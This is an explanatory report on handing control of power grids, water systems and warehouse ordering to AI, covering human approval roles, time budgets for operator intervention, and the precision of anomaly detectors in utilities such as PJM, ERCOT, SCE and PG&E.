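# Handing real-time control of power grids, water systems and logistics to AI

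## How grids, water systems and supply chains are controlled today

Power grids, water systems and supply chains have to match supply to demand around the clock, and machines have long done most of that work. They hold generators at the right speed, start and stop pumps, and reorder stock. Staff in control rooms and planning offices choose the targets, watch the results and handle what the machines can't. Operators are now adding artificial intelligence (AI) to these controls. It mostly detects faults, predicts breakdowns or advises staff, but in a few places it acts without a person approving each action.

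Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers and devices that monitor or directly change physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and valves. Unlike an error in an office spreadsheet, which has no effect until someone acts on it, a wrong number in an OT system can directly cause a tank to drain. Following a single command is the easiest way to see who decides what.

### A generator changes its output

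A grid has to produce as much power as its customers are using at every moment. In North America, the current alternates at 60 cycles per second (60 hertz, or Hz). That frequency drops when customers draw more power than the plants supply, and rises when they draw less. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the grid's reliability standards. Its *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) compares the grid to a water utility whose pumps have to hold the level in a tank. The water level represents the frequency, and the pumps represent the power plants.

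PJM runs the grid across a stretch of the eastern United States from New Jersey to Illinois. About once a minute, its software turns meter readings into a consistent picture of what every plant and line is doing. Every five minutes, a dispatch program combines that picture with a demand forecast and the prices at which generators have offered to run. According to PJM's *Energy and Ancillary Services Market Operations* (2025), the program searches for the cheapest set of outputs that will meet the demand forecast for eight to ten minutes ahead without overloading transmission lines. Shah (2024), in *Education*, a PJM slide deck, describes a plant that is producing 60 megawatts (MW) and can change its output by 2 MW a minute. Its last instruction was to produce 70 MW. Because the plant can reach that level within five minutes, the program starts from 70 MW and can set a target of 80 MW for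 the five minutes after that.

So far this is only a proposal. The calculation takes about a minute and a half, and Shah allows about two minutes more for review, which is enough for a sanity check but hardly enough to redo the calculation. PJM (2019) explained that dispatchers rely largely on experience, looking for outputs that seem too high or too low, checking that the right generators are moving, and treating a strange price as a possible sign of bad input data.

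Once the solution is approved, the new target passes through automatic generation control (AGC), software that runs every two seconds. AGC checks the target against the range the plant has offered and, according to PJM (2024), sends it out within about ten seconds. The plant's own controls then open a fuel or steam valve. The 80 MW is now a setpoint, the value that a local controller tries to hold, such as a pressure or a power output.

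Two faster controls also adjust generators between these instructions, without human approval. AGC raises or lowers the output of certain plants every few seconds to correct small imbalances. A governor, a device at the generator, senses frequency and adjusts the power going in, much as cruise control holds a car's speed. It works in milliseconds to seconds, faster than AGC and well before a control room could respond.

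Independent protection devices disconnect or shut down equipment when a measurement crosses a limit. Some protect a single transformer or line, while others protect the whole grid by cutting off demand. On the Texas grid, which ERCOT runs, relays automatically disconnect customers who have agreed to this in return for payment when the frequency falls to 59.70 Hz (ERCOT, 2025).

### A pump refills a tank

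Nasby (2021) describes a well site where an ultrasonic sensor measures the depth of water in a chamber. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a small, rugged industrial computer, reads the depth, starts the well pump when the water falls to one setpoint, and stops it when the water reaches another. Staff can enter new setpoints on a screen in the supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, which a control room uses to read remote sensors and send commands.

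Later questions about taking back control depend on parts like the wiring between a controller and a pump. The University of Kentucky's *Control Equipment* describes a typical pump station where the local controller is a remote terminal unit (RTU), which also reports to the control centre. The RTU sends a start signal through a 110-volt circuit, heavier switchgear puts 480 volts on the motor, and a contact signals back that the pump is running. Turning a wall switch from "remote" to "local" stops the RTU from operating the pump and lets someone operate it with the buttons on the panel.

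Valves work in much the same way but more slowly. If an operator asks for 5 psi more pressure, the RTU drives a small motor for about five seconds and stops. Large control valves can take up to ten minutes to open fully, because engineers gear them down to avoid pressure surges. If communication fails, the valve stays where it was.

A person chose the water level at which the pump starts. No one approved this particular start, or the one before it.

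### A warehouse reorders stock

Supply chain control relies more on paperwork and less on machinery than control of grids or water systems. When a worker scans a case of goods out of the warehouse, inventory software subtracts it from the stock record. Suppose the warehouse ships 40 cases a day, the supplier takes five days to deliver, and a planner wants 60 cases in reserve for bad weeks. The planner sets the reorder point at 260 cases, which is five days of shipments plus the reserve. When stock on hand plus stock on order falls to 260, the software drafts a purchase order.

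Depending on company policy, the software may send small, routine orders straight to the supplier, while a buyer has to approve anything large or unusual. The supplier's system checks its stock and books a truck, and some days later a worker at the loading dock scans the delivery in. The weak point is the stock record, because if someone miscounts or forgets to scan an item, the software applies the reorder rule to the wrong number.

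A bad purchase order is usually easier to undo than a bad valve command, because there are hours or days to cancel it. The decision still matters, because the same rule may be ordering tens of thousands of products, and nobody reads that many orders.

### Where AI sits in the hierarchy

Engineers commonly sort this equipment into levels using the Purdue model, which runs from sensors at the bottom to the business office at the top. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies from seven countries used the model to map where AI is appearing. The table condenses the one in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025).

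| Purdue level | What sits there | Example AI uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Field devices | Sensors, and actuators such as motors and valves | Supplying data to train models or to identify significant deviations |
| 1: Local controllers | PLCs and RTUs | Small pre-trained models for spotting anomalies, balancing load or keeping a known safe state |
| 2: Local supervisory | SCADA, distributed control systems, operator screens | Finding early signs of equipment trouble and alerting operators |
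| 3: Site-wide supervisory | Production management systems and historians (databases of past measurements) | Predicting maintenance needs; recommending actions to operators |
| 4 and 5: Enterprise and business networks | Business IT | Improving business processes, including with AI agents and language models; analysing OT and IT data together for threats and anomalies |

The tank's depth sensor and pump motor belong at level 0, its PLC at level 1 and the setpoint screen at level 2. The warehouse's ordering software belongs at level 4. Grids fit the model less neatly because it originated in manufacturing, and operators in a control room like PJM's direct plants owned by many companies.

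The right-hand column is mostly detection, prediction and advice. The AI comes close to moving equipment only at level 1, where it consists of small models that engineers trained beforehand. CISA and its partners place predictive models typically at levels 0 to 3 and large language models at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. The table includes both established and potential uses, so it shows where AI could be used rather than how widely it is installed.

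### Automation and AI

"AI runs the pumps" can mean at least four different things, and anyone judging a proposal needs to know which one it means. CISA and its partners define AI broadly enough to include ladder logic, the simple diagram-like language engineers use to program PLCs. Under that definition, the controller on the tank above has always counted as AI.

Fixed automatic rules are the oldest and most common form of control. Examples include the pump's start and stop levels, the relay's 59.70 Hz setting and the reorder point of 260 cases. An engineer can read the rule and predict what it will do for any measurement.

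PJM's dispatch program, by contrast, optimises using an explicit model. People wrote down a goal (lowest production cost) and a set of limits (meet the forecast, don't overload lines, keep reserves), and the program uses a standard method called linear programming to search for the best answer. Nobody can predict each answer, but anyone with access can check it against the goal and the limits. Errors often come from the input. Shah describes a solar farm producing 50 MW whose owner has left its stated maximum at 100. To relieve an overloaded line, the program calls for the full 100 and treats the overload as solved. The extra 50 MW never arrives, the line stays overloaded, and a dispatcher has to call on another plant by hand.

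In machine learning, software derives its behaviour from data rather than from rules written by an engineer. A demand forecast, for example, is trained on past weather and consumption. Reinforcement learning (RL), the branch that matters most for control, trains a controller by trial and error, usually in a simulator, to maximise a numerical reward. An RL pump controller might gain reward for saving electricity and lose it whenever pressure drops too low. The trained controller can be very good, but it consists of a large set of learned numbers. Engineers can't tell from reading them what the controller will do on an unusual day, so they have to test it.

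AI agents are the newest addition to these systems. An agent is software, usually built on a large language model, that plans steps and uses tools to carry them out. Developers usually build some randomness into language models, so the same request may not produce the same answer twice, which is a drawback in software that controls equipment such as valves. On the grid, agents work further from the equipment. NLR, the US laboratory that produced *Super Intelligence for the Power Grid* ("super intelligence" is its term for AI), is developing agents that prepare planning studies, run the simulations and summarise the findings. Human experts check the assumptions and approve the decisions.

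Real systems combine these methods. A learned forecast can feed an explicit optimisation, which sends a setpoint to a controller running a fixed rule, with a protection relay as backup. Only the forecast is new, and calling the whole chain "AI" obscures that.

Unattended control is not new. AGC dates from the mid-twentieth century, according to IEEE's *Automatic generation control*, and lecture notes from Iowa State University describe its basic form as still in use. Grid operators decided decades ago that a machine may change a generator's output without human approval. The open question is which further decisions to give to a system that learned its behaviour, when the people responsible can't determine that behaviour by reading a set of written rules.

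### Who approves, and who only watches

Four terms describe how much a machine may do and what the person's job is.

In advisory mode, the AI recommends an action and a person decides whether to carry it out. CISA and its partners give the example of a machine learning system that recommends when to take a machine out of service for maintenance. The system can read plant data but cannot write to any equipment. ERCOT's white paper *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) argues for similar tools that would give control room operators real-time recommendations.

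In closed-loop control, the controller reads measurements and adjusts the equipment itself, without anyone approving each action. In Texas, conventional software signals generators as often as every four seconds to hold the grid's frequency near 60 Hz, as ESIG's *ERCOT Regulation Service* describes. Such control is routine and does not require machine learning.

A human in the loop must approve an action before it takes effect. PJM's five-minute dispatch worked this way in July 2020, when PJM (2020) stated in a filing that the dispatcher had to approve a solution manually. By October, PJM (2020) was investigating a design in which software would approve a solution automatically if no dispatcher had done so for that interval. Under that design, a solution could take effect without a person approving it. The practice may have changed since July 2020, so any claim that a person approves every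 PJM dispatch needs a date.

A human on the loop watches the system act by itself and can intervene. ERCOT runs the same kind of five-minute optimisation as PJM. Under its operating manual, the operator at the real-time desk must check that the program has reached a reasonable solution, and must match generation to demand another way if the program fails. The operator may even cut off customers without asking a superior. The two companies use similar technology, so the person's role was a choice rather than a mathematical requirement.

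Being on the loop is useful only if there is another way to run the plant. The fallback is the conventional automatic or manual control that takes over when the AI fails or someone switches it off. Grid operators were required to have a fallback long before AI. NERC's *Standard BAL-005-0* (2005), since replaced, required them to run automatic generation control (AGC) continuously and adjust generation by hand if it stopped working.

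A safety gate is a separate check that blocks or corrects a proposed action before it reaches equipment. PJM does something similar but simpler when it checks each target against the plant's offered range. Protection, which is easily confused with a gate, trips when the equipment itself has crossed a limit, whatever the cause.

Engineers can also test a controller before giving it any authority. They can run it on a digital twin, a simulation of a particular installation updated with live data. They can also run it in shadow mode, in which the AI receives live data and the system records its decisions without carrying them out. Shadow mode shows what the AI would have done under real conditions, including faults, but not how the pumps and pipes would have responded.

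## Working out whether a person has time to step in

A human in the loop is useful only if the process leaves that person enough time to decide. Anyone judging a proposal can check this by subtracting the time the person needs from the time the process allows. The check has to be repeated for each decision, because the same company may have two seconds for one and two days for another.

The time available for human review is the time between something going wrong and serious harm, such as customers losing power or a tank running dry, minus the time it takes to detect the problem, understand it, tell whoever has to act, and carry out the action. If the result is negative, no approval step will work, however well trained the staff are. Either an automatic device has to act, or someone has to make the decision earlier.

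The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a careful version of this for reactor staff who have to operate equipment by hand during a fire. Its 2007 guide, *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions*, counts the available time from the first cue that action is needed. Diagnosis and implementation each use up part of that time. Implementation includes fetching tools, walking to the equipment and checking afterwards that the action worked.

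The guide also distinguishes feasible actions from reliable ones. A crew that succeeds once in three attempts has shown that an action is feasible. The NRC wants different crews to succeed repeatedly under somewhat varying conditions before it calls the action reliable. A vendor's demonstration in which one operator overrides the AI in time is therefore weak evidence that operators can do so reliably.

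### A large power plant trips

When a power plant suddenly disconnects, the remaining generators keep spinning and give up some of their stored energy to cover the gap. They slow down as they do so, and the grid's frequency falls with them. The initial rate is:

rate of frequency change = lost power × nominal frequency / (2 × inertia constant × system capacity)

The inertia constant is the number of seconds for which the machines could supply their full rated output from their rotation alone. Suppose a 50 Hz grid with 30 gigawatts (GW) of generators and an inertia constant of 3 seconds loses 1.5 GW. The machines hold 90 gigawatt-seconds of energy and lose about 1.7% of it each second. Stored energy depends on the square of speed, so their speed falls by only half that percentage, which is why the formula contains a 2. The frequency therefore drops by about 0.42 Hz per second.

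If nothing responds, the grid reaches 49 Hz in about 2.4 seconds, while an operator would still be reading the first alarm. Grids in continental Europe start disconnecting customers automatically at roughly that frequency. In practice, governors and batteries respond sooner and slow the fall. If solar and wind plants that add no inertia replaced half of the spinning machines, the 2.4 seconds would shrink to 1.2. The final collapse in the Iberian blackout of April 2025 also took only seconds.

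### A tank drains

A water tank holds 2,000 cubic metres, and customers draw 500 cubic metres an hour more than the pumps supply. It will be empty in four hours.

Suppose the low-level alarm sounds when the tank is half full. Detection has then used two of the four hours. The operator takes 10 minutes to work out that a pump has failed and 10 more to reach a technician, who needs 45 minutes to drive out and start the standby pump. That leaves 55 minutes for review, which is plenty of time to phone a supervisor.

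Most of the lost time went on detecting the unusual outflow. Software that detected it after 15 minutes would leave 2 hours and 40 minutes for review, even if it controlled nothing. So AI can give people more time to step in, as well as replace them. This does not apply to pressure surges, which a fast-closing valve can cause within seconds.

### An order waits for the cut-off

The warehouse described earlier ships 40 cases a day and keeps 60 in reserve. Suppose its supplier accepts orders until 4 pm and the software drafts one at 2 pm. The buyer appears to have two hours to step in.

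At average demand, though, an order placed a day late arrives when 20 cases remain instead of 60. That margin is thin, but nobody goes without. An order placed two days late would leave the warehouse 20 cases short. The real deadline is therefore tomorrow's cut-off, 26 hours away, although a busy week would bring it forward. If the software drafts 400 orders at once, a reviewer has only 18 seconds for each in two hours, so the reviewer's workload may matter more than the deadline.

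If an order is too large, a person has until the supplier ships it to step in. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) treats the speed at which a system acts and its authority to make commitments as separate dimensions of autonomy. The distinction is useful here because software can draft an order in a second and hold it until just before the cut-off, which gives the buyer time to cancel at no cost.

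### How long people take

Chemical engineers sometimes count an operator's response to an alarm as a layer of protection, so their industry has had to set numerical limits for it. In *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations*, Bridges (2017) recommends that the whole response take no more than half the time available. That half should be longer than 5 minutes if staff can fix the problem from the control room, and longer than 10 minutes if someone has to go out to the equipment. Bridges also recommends that staff practise until they fail less than one time in ten, which may mean drilling every operator on every alarm each year.

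exida's *Saved by the Bell* (2009) is more cautious. The consultancy gives an operator the same 90% chance of success, but only with more than 20 minutes, proper training, clear indications and someone always watching. Both sets of numbers are rules of thumb, so a site's own timed drills are better evidence than either.

PSLG's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, the British guidance that followed the 2005 Buncefield explosion, shows how engineers use such times. In one example, fuel enters a tank at 1,200 cubic metres an hour. The designers allow two minutes for an automatic trip to stop the flow and five minutes for staff to stop it after an alarm. Five minutes of flow raises the level by 0.2 metres, so they set the alarm 0.2 metres below the trip. In another example, a company timed its emergency exercises and settled on ten minutes for every tank. *Why is alarm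 management an issue?*, from the British safety regulator HSE, says alarms should be set early enough for operators to respond before the situation escalates.

The water tank above fails Bridges' test. Its alarm leaves two hours, and the response takes 65 minutes without any pause for review, which is more than the 60 minutes the test allows. Raising the alarm level to 1,200 cubic metres, which is much cheaper than an autonomous controller, gives 144 minutes. Half of that is 72, so the plan passes with seven minutes to spare.

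Engineers disagree about how far to rely on operators, even when operators have enough time to respond. *Safety and environmental standards* bars engineers from claiming safety integrity level 2, roughly a hundredfold reduction in risk, for any safety function that includes an operator's response. *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards*, a survey of more than 200 safety practitioners, found that some companies give alarms no credit for reducing risk, while others credit them with a hundredfold reduction. A proposal that relies on an operator to intervene should therefore state how often the operator is assumed to fail.

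PJM's dispatchers have about two minutes for each solution, which is much less than these times, so counting their review as a layer of protection would be a mistake.

### Overloaded lines and deciding early

Grid operators have much longer to respond to some emergencies than to a falling frequency. NERC's *Transmission Operations*, a binding reliability standard, covers limits whose violation could lead to instability or cascading outages across a wide area. A transmission operator may exceed each of these limits for no longer than a set time, called Tv. NERC's glossary caps Tv at 30 minutes, and it may be shorter for an individual limit.

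Operators have 30 minutes to bring the grid back within the limit, including the time it takes to detect the problem, decide what to do and act. The same standard requires a full assessment of the grid at least every 30 minutes. Detection could take the full 30 minutes if operators relied on that assessment alone, so they also have to monitor equipment between assessments and start their prepared plan when either the assessment or the monitoring shows that a limit has been exceeded.

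Individual lines have time limits too, because a wire takes a while to overheat. ReliabilityFirst's *System Operating Limits* (2023), from one of the regional bodies that enforce NERC's standards, gives the example of a line that can carry 800 megavolt-amperes (MVA, a measure of electrical loading) continuously, 900 for four hours and 950 for 15 minutes. Suppose the loss of a neighbouring line would push its load to 940. Operators would have 15 minutes after the loss to bring the load down. If their plan would take longer, they may have to reduce the load before anything fails.

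Even if a response is too fast for people, a person can often make the decision the day before. This option is easy to overlook when someone argues that a decision has to be left to a machine because of its speed. It is somewhat less efficient, because the grid runs more expensive plants to guard against a fault that usually doesn't happen.

### Decisions that are slow but hard to undo

Whether a person should review a decision depends on more than whether there is time. *A-CPES* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a proposed framework for using AI agents in energy systems, combines reaction time with how physically irreversible an error would be and how much information the decision needs from different parts of the system.

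Zhang and colleagues' main example is rescheduling power plants during the day. The task requires a lot of information, the next cycle can partly correct a mistake, and staff have minutes to react. The researchers would let an agent do the work while a person checks it at set stages. They consider full advisory mode too slow because a person would have to digest every result and act on it within a 15-minute cycle. They also reject looser supervision because somebody has to decide which limit to relax when no schedule satisfies them all, and the agent may not have the authority to do that.

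Irreversibility can also favour an action that looks drastic. Californian utilities sometimes cut power in dry, windy weather so that their lines don't start fires. They can restore the power later, but a fire could cause deaths. Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, an Idaho National Laboratory report, to argue that safety should come first in any automated grid decision.

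In the same report, Stewart and colleagues ranked several uses of AI by what could happen if someone fed the system false data or tampered with the model, or if flawed feedback skewed it. Their criteria included the size and length of an outage, safety, equipment damage, cost, and how hard the system becomes to reason about. Predictive maintenance ranked lowest, and locating faults ranked moderate to high. Autonomous grid control ranked highest because false frequency readings, for example, could make the AI split the grid when nothing was wrong.

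Stewart and colleagues then rated the consequences of doing without AI as high for fault detection, moderate for autonomous grid control and low for predictive maintenance. They gave no probabilities with these qualitative ratings, and they warn that a rating may differ between installations. Taken at face value, the ratings support using AI to find faults well before using it to control the grid.

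### Whether AI belongs in the fastest controls

Zhang and colleagues would keep AI agents out of protection and the frequency controls that act within milliseconds to seconds. Engineers approve such equipment by testing a design, fixing its settings and relying on it to keep behaving as it did in the test. They can approve a reinforcement learning controller the same way if they freeze its learned parameters. But an agent's behaviour depends on what it has just read, what it remembers and which tools it can use, so it may not behave as it did when it was tested.

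They see agents as useful for decisions that take minutes to days, where staff already piece together weather forecasts, outage plans and market information. The lower end of that range is a little unclear, because they would also let an agent manage voltage or schedule batteries over seconds to minutes, within limits that a person sets. Their argument is conceptual, and the few prototype agents they cite for energy systems work only in simulation.

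In support of faster AI, Stewart and colleagues argue that the grid is becoming too complex for people to weigh the trade-offs in real time, and that delay has its own drawbacks. They point to AI in substations or field devices, where it could isolate a fault or regulate voltage in under a second. The frequency formula supports part of this argument, since less inertia leaves less time to respond.

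A fast controller doesn't have to be a learned one. Governors and relays already act without waiting for a person, and a battery can follow a fixed rule just as quickly. Supporters of learned control need to show cases where the fixed rule acts in time but does the wrong thing, and the learned controller does better. They also need to account for the AI's delays. Stewart and colleagues describe a battery that has to respond within one second but whose data takes five seconds to arrive, and a better model would not shorten that delay.

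The two positions conflict less than they seem to. The objection to agents is that their behaviour changes after testing, which mostly doesn't apply to a small learned controller whose settings engineers have frozen. Such a controller, backed up by conventional protection, is a more plausible choice than an agent for decisions that take seconds.

### Sorting the decisions

The table below is a starting point that combines the time budget with reversibility and consequence. The times will differ from site to site.

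| Decision | Time before serious harm | If the decision is wrong | Who or what should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnect a short-circuited line | Fractions of a second | May overload neighbouring lines | Conventional protection |
| Stop frequency falling after a large plant trips | About 2 seconds in the example | Customers lose power | Conventional automatic controls; a learned controller only if frozen, tested and backed by protection |
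| Adjust voltage across an area | Seconds to minutes | Usually reversible if caught early | Closed-loop control within set limits, human on the loop |
| Relieve a line loaded above its four-hour rating | 15 minutes in the example | Damaged line or wider outage | A person following a prepared plan, before the fault if the plan takes too long |
| Reschedule power plants during the day | Minutes to hours | Next cycle can partly correct it | AI prepares the schedule, human in the loop at set stages |
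| Start a pump to refill a tank | Hours | Staff can stop the pump | Fixed rule, or closed-loop AI between level limits, human on the loop |
| Change the chemical dose in drinking water | Minutes to hours | Nobody can recall water that people have drunk | Human in the loop for changes outside a narrow range |
| Cut power to prevent a wildfire | Hours, if forecasts give warning | An unnecessary outage, or a fire | A person, with AI in advisory mode |
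| Send a routine stock order | About a day | Buyer can cancel before shipment | Closed-loop control with a cap on order size |
| Place an unusually large order | A day or more | Expensive to reverse after shipment | Human in the loop |
| Schedule maintenance on a transformer | Days to weeks | Wasted work or a missed fault | A person, with AI in advisory mode |

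## Judging AI that detects anomalies

An anomaly detector is software that compares an installation's measurements with what is normal for it and raises an alarm when they differ too much, so that operators have more time to deal with a problem. Whether an alarm should also start a pump or open a breaker automatically depends on how often the alarms are right, and published scores are a poor guide to that.

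### From a reading to an alarm

Suppose engineers want to detect leaks downstream of a water tank. They train a model on several months of readings taken when, as far as they know, nothing was wrong. The model learns how the flow out of the tank varies with the time of day and the weather, and predicts each new reading. For 3 am it predicts 120 cubic metres an hour, but the meter shows 165.

Whether a gap of 45 is large depends on how far off the model usually is. If its errors on normal nights have a standard deviation of 10, this gap is 4.5 standard deviations, so an alarm with a threshold of 4 standard deviations would go off.

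Software that monitors many sensors has to combine the gaps into one score. Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues (2026), in *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network*, tested a detector on a small water treatment plant with 51 sensors and actuators. They squared the gaps in the continuous readings and averaged the errors across the plant. Averaging can hide a fault that affects only one sensor. If one signal is off by five standard deviations and the other 50 are normal, the average squared gap rises only from about 1 to about 1.5. Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, used the largest gap instead, which makes a single bad sensor easier to detect but also makes the score sensitive to a single noisy one.

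Koistinen and colleagues held back a stretch of normal data and set the threshold at a level that only 0.1% of its scores exceeded. With a reading every ten seconds, that means a false alarm about every three hours. The threshold applies to sudden jumps in the score, so it is less sensitive to a fault that grows slowly.

The 0.1% also holds only while the plant behaves as it did when engineers set the threshold. A detector calibrated in a wet spring may raise far more alarms in a dry summer. Koistinen and colleagues treat a gradual rise in alarms as a sign that the model no longer fits the plant. The training data can also cause missed alarms. If a pipe was already leaking when training began, the model treats the leak as normal.

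### Four ways to define normal

Statistical process control, the oldest of the common methods, is conventional automation. Engineers calculate a measurement's average and standard deviation, then set limits, often three standard deviations either side of the average. If the readings follow a bell curve, about one normal reading in 370 falls outside the limits, which is about four false alarms a day at one reading a minute. A variant called the cumulative sum adds up small deviations to find slow changes that never cross the limits. Fixed limits work badly for anything with a strong daily rhythm, such as water demand, because a flow that is ordinary at 7 am may mean a burst pipe at 3 am.

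Forecasting models deal with this by predicting a different value for each hour, as in the tank example. They may use simple statistical formulas or machine learning. But if a model relies heavily on recent readings, its predictions will follow a slow fault downwards, because each prediction is based on readings that are already slightly worse.

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses the readings from many sensors into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the readings from them. It rebuilds unfamiliar combinations of readings less accurately than familiar ones, so a large error suggests an anomaly. This helps when each reading looks normal but the combination doesn't, such as when a pump draws full power while the flow is low. ERCOT, which already uses an automated detector for spikes in market prices, describes autoencoders as a way to find voltage fluctuations and unusual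 energy use. Principal component analysis (PCA), an older statistical method, does something similar using only straight-line relationships between sensors.

Checks against physical laws need no training. Water that enters a tank has to leave it or raise the level. If meters show 400 cubic metres an hour going in and 380 coming out, the tank should gain 20. If it is losing 40, 60 cubic metres an hour are unaccounted for, and there is a leak, a faulty meter or a false reading. If an attacker falsified one sensor within its normal range, the readings would fail this check unless the related ones changed to match. Meter accuracy limits the check, because an error of 2% on a flow of 400 is 8 cubic metres an hour, which is enough to hide a smaller leak.

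Physical checks work well with autoencoders because they can confirm what an autoencoder flags, and their results are much easier to explain to an operator.

### Why most alarms can be false

A detector that checks one reading a minute and wrongly flags 0.1% of normal readings would raise about 526 false alarms a year, since a year has 525,600 minutes. If the installation has ten real faults a year and the detector catches nine, its precision, the share of alarms that are real, is 9 / (9 + 526), or about 1.7%. Staff who responded to every alarm would find nothing wrong about 98 times out of 100, even though the detector catches 90% of faults and correctly passes 99.9% of normal readings.

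This calculation makes the detector look a little worse than it is, because it counts each real fault once but every false reading separately. False readings tend to come in runs, since a sticking sensor or an unusual burst of demand usually lasts longer than a minute. If the runs last five minutes on average, counting each run as one event turns 526 false readings into about 105 false events.

Engineers can also require the reading to stay abnormal for a while before the alarm sounds. False readings aren't independent. If they were, requiring three in a row would leave about one false alarm every 1,900 years, so a rate that low in a proposal deserves suspicion. In the table, each false reading has an 80% chance of being followed by another, which gives the five-minute average.

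| Alarm rule | False alarms a year | Real faults caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every flagged reading | 526 | 9 | 1.7% |
| Flagged readings grouped into events | 105 | 9 | 8% |
| Three flagged readings in a row | 67 | 9 | 12% |
| Ten flagged readings in a row | 14 | 9 | 39% |
| Ten in a row, if two faults are too short | 14 | 7 | 33% |

Waiting for ten readings adds nine minutes to the detection time. That delay is acceptable for the tank described earlier, but probably not for a power line that is allowed to stay overloaded for only 15 minutes. Even with the ten-reading rule, a utility with 200 detectors would get about eight false alarms a day.

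### Power lines

Ageing equipment on a power line often distorts the voltage and current slightly before it fails. Protective relays do not respond to these distortions because they are built for much larger changes. Southern California Edison (SCE) developed a machine learning system called Advanced Waveform Anomaly Recognition (AWARE) to detect the distortions.

Recorders in SCE's substations capture the shape of the voltage and current waves. AWARE uses physical models to clean up the signal, looks for deviations from normal, and compares them with a library of known fault patterns. A failing underground cable, for example, leaves a different pattern from an overhead wire arcing because of an animal. According to T&D World (2025), a trade magazine, engineers receive the results on a dedicated screen and by email and share them with field crews. AWARE doesn't replace the relays or operate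 any equipment.

T&D World reports that during the pilot, AWARE located problems to within the immediate vicinity 80% of the time when it had smart meter data. Southern California Edison's *New Technology Improves Grid Reliability* puts the figure at more than 80% and says the tool is in use in "several locations". Both figures measure how well AWARE locates problems, but neither account gives the number of missed faults or false alarms, so nobody can calculate its precision from them. The utility also says AWARE predicts how soon equipment may fail, a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

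The evidence does not establish that AWARE already monitors SCE's whole grid in real time. In June 2026 an SCE engineer, Michael Balestrieri, said in Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *New AI-enhanced tools detect electrical arcing, reduce wildfires* that the company had no automated way to process its fault-recorder data rapidly. This is hard to reconcile with T&D World's description of continuous, real-time analysis. AWARE may cover only a few sites, or it may be too slow for emergencies.

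ORNL is working with SCE on another detector, for electrical arcs. When a fallen line arcs to the ground, the current may rise too little to trip the circuit breaker, and the arc can start a fire. The researchers trained their system on more than 5,700 recorded waveforms and found a strong correlation between its detections and SCE's past outages. They are now validating it on five years of SCE data and plan to test it on a demonstration circuit. The results so far come from recorded data, so the false-alarm rate in daily use is still unknown.

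The clearest live deployment is at PG&E, which serves much of northern and central California. In May 2026 it opened a monitoring centre that collects data from more than 5.5 million sensors (PG&E, 2026). Machine learning models flag anomalies in the data, and a trained team reviews them and decides whether to send a crew. One alert in Nevada County led a crew to a transformer with melted insulation. The models have to keep false alarms very rare, because even one per sensor per year would give the team about 15,000 a day.

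PG&E says it intercepted 17 potential ignitions in high-risk areas in 2025. Counting each one requires a judgement about what would have happened otherwise, and PG&E doesn't say how many crews found nothing.

A comparison with similar lines would be better evidence. *Quantifying the Economic Value of Active Grid Response in High Fire-Risk Areas* (Cody Warner and Calderon, 2026) used PG&E's records from 2022 to 2025 to study Gridscopes, sensors that PG&E installs on its lines. It compares the change in ignitions after installation with the change over the same period where there were no sensors, and associates the sensors with a 48% reduction. The manufacturer, Gridware, calls the study a research partnership and says it covered PG&E's 80 riskiest circuits. If PG&E cleared trees or buried cables on those circuits at about the same time, that work may explain some of the reduction. The 48%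 also reflects the sensors, software and crews together, so it is weak evidence of any one model's accuracy.

### Stock records and deliveries

Supply chain detectors compare records with expectations in the same way. The following figures are illustrative and don't come from a deployed system.

If a product sells an average of two units a day, and sales are random and independent, three days without a sale should happen about 0.25% of the time. Such a gap may mean that the shelf is empty even though the stock record shows units available. But a retailer with 20,000 products like this would see about 50 such gaps on any day by chance.

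Yet precision could be quite high. If 1% of the records are wrong and those products can't sell, the detector flags 200 real errors along with the 50 chance gaps, so 80% of its alarms are correct. The water detector's precision was only 1.7% because real faults were so rare. A worker can also check each alarm easily by counting the stock on the shelf. Letting the software correct records automatically is riskier, because after each false alarm it would write off stock that exists and might order more.

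Shifts in demand are harder to see in a single reading. Suppose shipments from the warehouse described earlier rise from 40 cases a day to 50, and normally vary by about 10. No single day looks unusual. But after ten days the total is 100 cases higher than expected, while chance would typically account for about 32, so a cumulative sum would detect the shift. The delay matters because at 50 cases a day, a new order arrives when 10 cases are left instead of 60.

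To catch late deliveries, the detector compares each shipment's progress with the usual timetable. If a supplier normally takes five days and nobody has scanned the goods out by day four, a planner can start looking for another source before the delivery is officially late.

### Leaks and contamination

Water companies can look for leaks without machine learning by measuring the flow into a district at night, when customers use little water. If the flow at 3 am is normally 10 cubic metres an hour and it stays at 14 for several nights, the extra 4 may well be a leak. During the day, the same increase would be hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in demand. To improve on this method, a learned detector has to find leaks sooner, find smaller ones, or locate them better.

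Public benchmarks can't fully settle whether an AI detects anomalies well in a real system. BattLeDIM, a well-known leak detection competition, relies entirely on simulated data, according to *AquaSense-ICS* (Neji, Fourati and Chaari Fourati, 2026). Simulated pipes usually match the map, but a real network may have a valve that someone left half closed years ago.

Neji and colleagues built their own dataset to test whether detectors can recognise false water-quality readings. They combined about eight hours of recordings from a small sensor station with a simulated pipe network, then added attacks such as replayed, frozen or slowly drifting readings. They scored the detectors with versions of F1, which has a maximum of 1 and combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of real anomalies that the detector catches).

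One standard model scored 0.9998 when the data was split at random into training and test sets and the labels were calculated from the same measurements that the model received. Both choices let a model score well without detecting anomalies. Readings a second or two apart are almost identical, so a random split puts near copies of the test data into the training set. A model can also reproduce the labels by relearning the formula used to calculate them.

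They then trained models on earlier data and tested them on later data, using labels that recorded which readings they had altered. No model beat a rule that labeled everything "normal". For types of attack missing from the training data, the best detectors averaged 0.64 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

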